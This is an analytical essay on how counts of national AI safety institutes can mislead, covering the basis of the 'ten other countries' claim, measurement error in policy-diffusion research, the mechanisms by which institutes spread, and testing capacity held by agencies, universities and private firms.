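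Most governments probably mean to use their institutes, though not always for testing. A government may want a seat in international talks, advice on standards or checks in its own languages, and a small office can help with all of these. Research on diffusion gives little reason to assume that governments copy an institution because they have checked that it works. *Policy Diffusion* contrasts a technocratic process of diffusion with a political one. In the conclusion to a volume they edited on the spread of economic policies, Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons argue that rational learning demands more information and inference than governments can manage in practice. They found much stronger support for competition and emulation as explanations for how policies spread.

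India shows how hard it is to judge a government's intentions from outside. The Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* says the government announced an institute in January 2025 and advertised for a director in May 2026. Sixteen months is a long delay, but it could result from slow hiring rules at a keen ministry rather than from indifference.

The claim that creating an institute makes a state more capable has the weakest evidence, because only the British and American institutes have a named pre-release test on record.

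A competent testing team does not by itself enable a state to deal with a dangerous model, because ministers may still not know who should act on its findings. In *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, Wählisch (2026) wrote on 3 September that the German government had yet to settle the institute's mandate, its relationship with other agencies and what happens when its researchers find a serious risk. The institute's legal form was also open to debate, and Pralle and colleagues were arguing for a GmbH, a limited company.

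### "10 other countries"

In November 2026 Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that governments had set up organisations like the British institute "in 10 other countries", partly in recognition of its success. They link this figure to a UK government press release from May 2024, *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*.

The release reports that ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul to work together towards a network. It does not report the Network's launch, which came six months later in San Francisco. Britain was one of the ten countries, so only nine others signed, or ten if the EU is counted as a country.

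The signatories had not all set up an institute either. Besides the British one, the release names only the American, Japanese and Singaporean institutes. Germany signed more than two years before it opened its own, and no Italian institute is on record. The Network's membership list does not support the figure any better, because it has ten members, or eight without Britain and the EU.

By November 2026 the total of ten was correct, even though the list behind it was wrong. Of the twelve bodies with the label, ten belong to countries other than Britain, and the remaining two are Britain's and the EU's. The press release also has ten signatories besides Britain, but they include Italy and the EU, whereas the ten countries with bodies include India and Kenya, which did not sign in Seoul.

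The governments that met in Seoul also cannot have been recognising the three years of work that the article praises, because the British institute was six months old at the time, though they may have admired the idea. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write about Britain and do not claim that the ten bodies can test models, but a reader who has just learned what the British institute does could easily assume that ten others do the same.

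### What miscounting does to research

Researchers who study diffusion often ask why some countries adopt an institution earlier than others. They record when each country adopted it and estimate how wealth, alliances or other countries' decisions affect a country's chance of adopting it in a given year. If they count a country as an adopter because it has a body called an institute, they learn what leads governments to announce institutes, which may differ from what leads governments to build them.

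Random mistakes usually make a cause look weaker than it is. Suppose a researcher wrongly records capacity in 10 per cent of the countries that lack it and misses it in 20 per cent of those that have it. If the true share with capacity is p, the recorded share is 0.1 + 0.7p. If half of rich countries and a fifth of poorer ones have capacity, the researcher will record 45 per cent and 24 per cent, so a true gap of 30 percentage points appears as 21.

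Measurement errors do more harm when they are related to the cause being studied. A country's chance of building an institute is its chance of announcing one multiplied by the chance that an announced institute becomes real, and a list of names reflects only the chance of announcing. In a hypothetical case, governments invited to a summit feel they should announce something, while other governments announce an institute only if they badly want one.

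| | 100 countries invited to a summit | 100 countries not invited |
|---|---|---|
| Announce an institute | 50 | 10 |
| Share of announced institutes that become real | 10% | 60% |
| Build an institute | 5 | 6 |

An invitation appears to make a country five times as likely to adopt an institute when researchers count institutes by name, but to make almost no difference, or slightly reduce the chance, when they count only working institutes.

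The date chosen for adoption can also change its apparent cause. Germany signed the Seoul statement in May 2024 but decided to found an institute only in June 2026, after the alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model. Mythos is a likely cause if adoption is dated to the decision, but it cannot be the cause if adoption is dated to Seoul. The opening date is also unclear, since Wählisch still described four cities as competing to host the institute days after dpa-AFX had reported its start in Berlin.

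Counting institutes by name also distorts the explanatory variable, because many studies use the number of earlier adopters to explain later adoption. A government that looked in 2026 for evidence that institutes work would have found a useful record of tests in two or three places, not ten. A diffusion count also falls only when a government formally closes its institute. The American centre has counted as one institute since 2023, both when it took part in joint tests in 2024 and when it was silent in late 2026.

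Better coding would not make up for the small number of institutes. Early results from a diffusion process can also change in size, or even in direction, as more countries adopt.

### Why the institutes spread

*The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (Dobbin, Simmons and Garrett, 2007) describes four theories of why policies spread between countries: coercion, competition, learning and social construction, which other researchers often call emulation. Each could explain a rising number of AI safety institutes.

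| Mechanism | Why a government would found an institute | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation | Responsible governments now seem to have one | Founders' stated reasons, and little interest in other institutes' results |
| Learning | Other institutes' work has proved useful | Dated results that the founders knew about |
| Competition | Rival countries might otherwise attract AI companies or investment | Founding dates that follow those of economic rivals |
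| Coercion | A powerful state or lender demands it | The threat, or the condition attached to aid |

The total number of institutes doesn't show whether countries learned from earlier institutes' results or simply copied other countries. Founding dates let a researcher rule out learning from results in the earliest cases, because the American and Japanese institutes came within three months of the British one, before there was much of a record to study. Germany's case is harder to judge because by 2026 it could have learned from the British institute's results or copied a respected neighbour.

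Governments might even have founded their institutes independently. Maggetti and Gilardi (2016), in *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms*, distinguish diffusion, in which one government's choice affects another's, from separate responses to the same pressure, which they compare to people opening umbrellas when it starts to rain. Governments that founded institutes because Mythos alarmed them would raise the count without having influenced one another.

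There is no evidence that anyone threatened a government into founding an institute. But Britain coordinates the Network and, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, often helped other countries set up their institutes. Maggetti and Gilardi use "diffusion" only for cases in which no central actor coordinates the spread, so the term may not fit part of the institutes' history.

Researchers disagree about how to use the available measures. In 114 articles published between 1990 and 2012, Maggetti and Gilardi found that authors used the number of previous adopters as a sign of emulation seven times, of learning four times and of competition once. The articles' authors used joint membership of an organisation as a sign of emulation 14 times, of learning seven times and of competition once. If membership of the Network predicted which governments expand their institutes, a researcher could find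 precedents for calling this emulation or learning. Maggetti and Gilardi recommend measuring one mechanism well instead of several badly, and a valid measure of learning has to include how successful the policy was elsewhere.

How institutes spread matters for capacity because emulation can spread an institution without spreading its budget. Maggetti and Gilardi describe how, as a policy becomes accepted, the burden of proof shifts to its opponents, who then have to justify not adopting it. A finance minister may now find it awkward to refuse an AI safety institute altogether, but can still refuse to give it more than $5 million a year. The number of institutes would then rise quickly while many stayed small, which is consistent with the known budgets. Other explanations also fit the budgets, such as caution about a new kind of body.

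Gilardi (2016) urges researchers to go beyond showing that "policy X has diffused". For AI safety institutes, a good start would be to ask officials what they knew about other institutes' results when they founded their own.

### The case for plain counts

A plain count takes little work and is easy to check. Anyone who counts from the Network's membership list will get ten, but people who rate the quality of each institute may disagree. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which rates the British institute, acknowledges that its ratings come from one analyst and that others could reasonably differ on borderline cases. The paper points to V-Dem, a research programme that uses expert ratings on hundreds of indicators and measures how far the raters disagree. The same approach would be feasible for a dozen institutes, but the raters would still lack most of the facts.

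Even simple counts vary. The British release counts ten countries plus the EU as signatories in Seoul, while the Australian Government writes of "10 countries, including Australia and the European Union". This disagreement is easy to resolve because the British release lists all eleven signatories, but a dispute about the competence of an institute's evaluators could last for years.

Membership is also a good measure of how many governments can exchange warnings about a dangerous model through a named office. The Seoul statement commits its signatories to share information about models' capabilities and risks and to monitor incidents. Each new member adds a possible link with every existing one, so ten members can form 45 pairs. A small office can pass on a warning about a danger it could never have discovered itself, as long as someone there understands the warning.

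Announcements can create obligations as well as state intentions. In November 2026 Canada joined Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway, the Netherlands and ten AI companies in a "Paris call for AI safety and security", according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The companies, which include Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to permit some independent testing and to give early warnings. It is unclear how anyone will enforce these promises, and the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta have not signed. But governments can now cite the promises when they ask for access. Of the six countries, only Canada and France have the institute label, and a list of signatories does not show whether either institute could use that access.

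Better data may not be available soon, because governments have legitimate reasons to keep some tests secret. An index full of guesses can be more misleading than a plain, clearly described count. A count can also come with a warning, as Stanford HAI's count of national AI strategies does.

### Capability outside the institutes

Counting institutes can also make a state look less capable than it is. The count includes no institute from China, which had 85 public or public-private AI supercomputers in 2025, compared with 41 in North America, according to Stanford HAI. Supercomputers alone do not test models, and Stanford HAI treats its figures as a proxy for high-end computing, not a full measure. But the figures are a good reason not to take China's absence from the count as a lack of ability.

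Intelligence agencies are the hardest to assess. The American National Security Agency may already be evaluating frontier models, and it has no reason to publicise its results. If the White House moves testing from the civilian centre to such an agency, the count of institutes stays the same and the United States may be just as able to test models, but allies and the public can no longer see that work.

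Britain has other AI programmes besides its institute. TVN24's *Pierwsza taka instytucja na świecie. Wielka Brytania przeznaczy miliony*, a Polish report from October 2026, lists £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents for defence, and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find software flaws. Together they will receive slightly more than the institute's additional £120 million. Neither programme exists to evaluate models, but both will need people who understand what AI can do in a cyberattack, and some of those people could probably help test models.

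Universities and public laboratories are another source of testing capability. Australia took part in joint tests through researchers at Data61 before it had an institute. The Hindustan Times article criticizes the lack of an Indian body dedicated solely to testing models released to Indian users. University groups and companies may still test models as part of broader work, and the article mentions that work on Indian benchmarks is under way. It also says that India cannot test models for itself. That may be true of the government, but the article is arguing for building an institute quickly.

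Private evaluators are different because a government cannot simply give them orders. Cavanaugh and Camilleri name Apollo Research and Faculty AI among the firms around the British institute, and describe growing competition from American non-profits. They put the wider British ecosystem at 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year, but these figures do not measure capacity to test frontier models, since AI assurance also covers far more ordinary products. A private evaluator adds to a state's capability if the government can hire it at short notice, trust its independence and get it access to the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute could set requirements for testing in critical infrastructure and that the national accreditation service could certify the firms that meet them. The state could then rely on some of this private expertise.

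A count of institutes therefore includes bodies that cannot test AI systems and leaves out bodies that can. These errors may partly cancel out, so the total could by luck be close to the number of capable states, but it would still be a poor guide to which states are capable.

### How to read a count

- Find the list behind the number. Check whether it includes the country of the person quoting it, and whether the EU counts as one member, as 27 countries or not at all.
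- Replace "have" with a more exact verb, such as signed, announced, opened, hired or tested. For example, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI in September 2026, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports. This is nearly twice the number of countries with an institute, and it shows demand for testing, not a supply of testers.
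- Look for the date of each entry, and find out whether a body would leave the list if it stopped working. If not, the count can only rise.
- Before reading a rise as growth, check that the definition has stayed the same. Governments can add an institute overnight by giving an existing office a new task.
- Do not treat the number as a minimum or a maximum for the number of states that can test AI. Where a country is missing from the list, look at its security agencies, laboratories and contractors before concluding that it has nothing.
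- If a decision depends on a particular country, ask its government which advanced model it tested most recently, when, and whose staff and computers it used.
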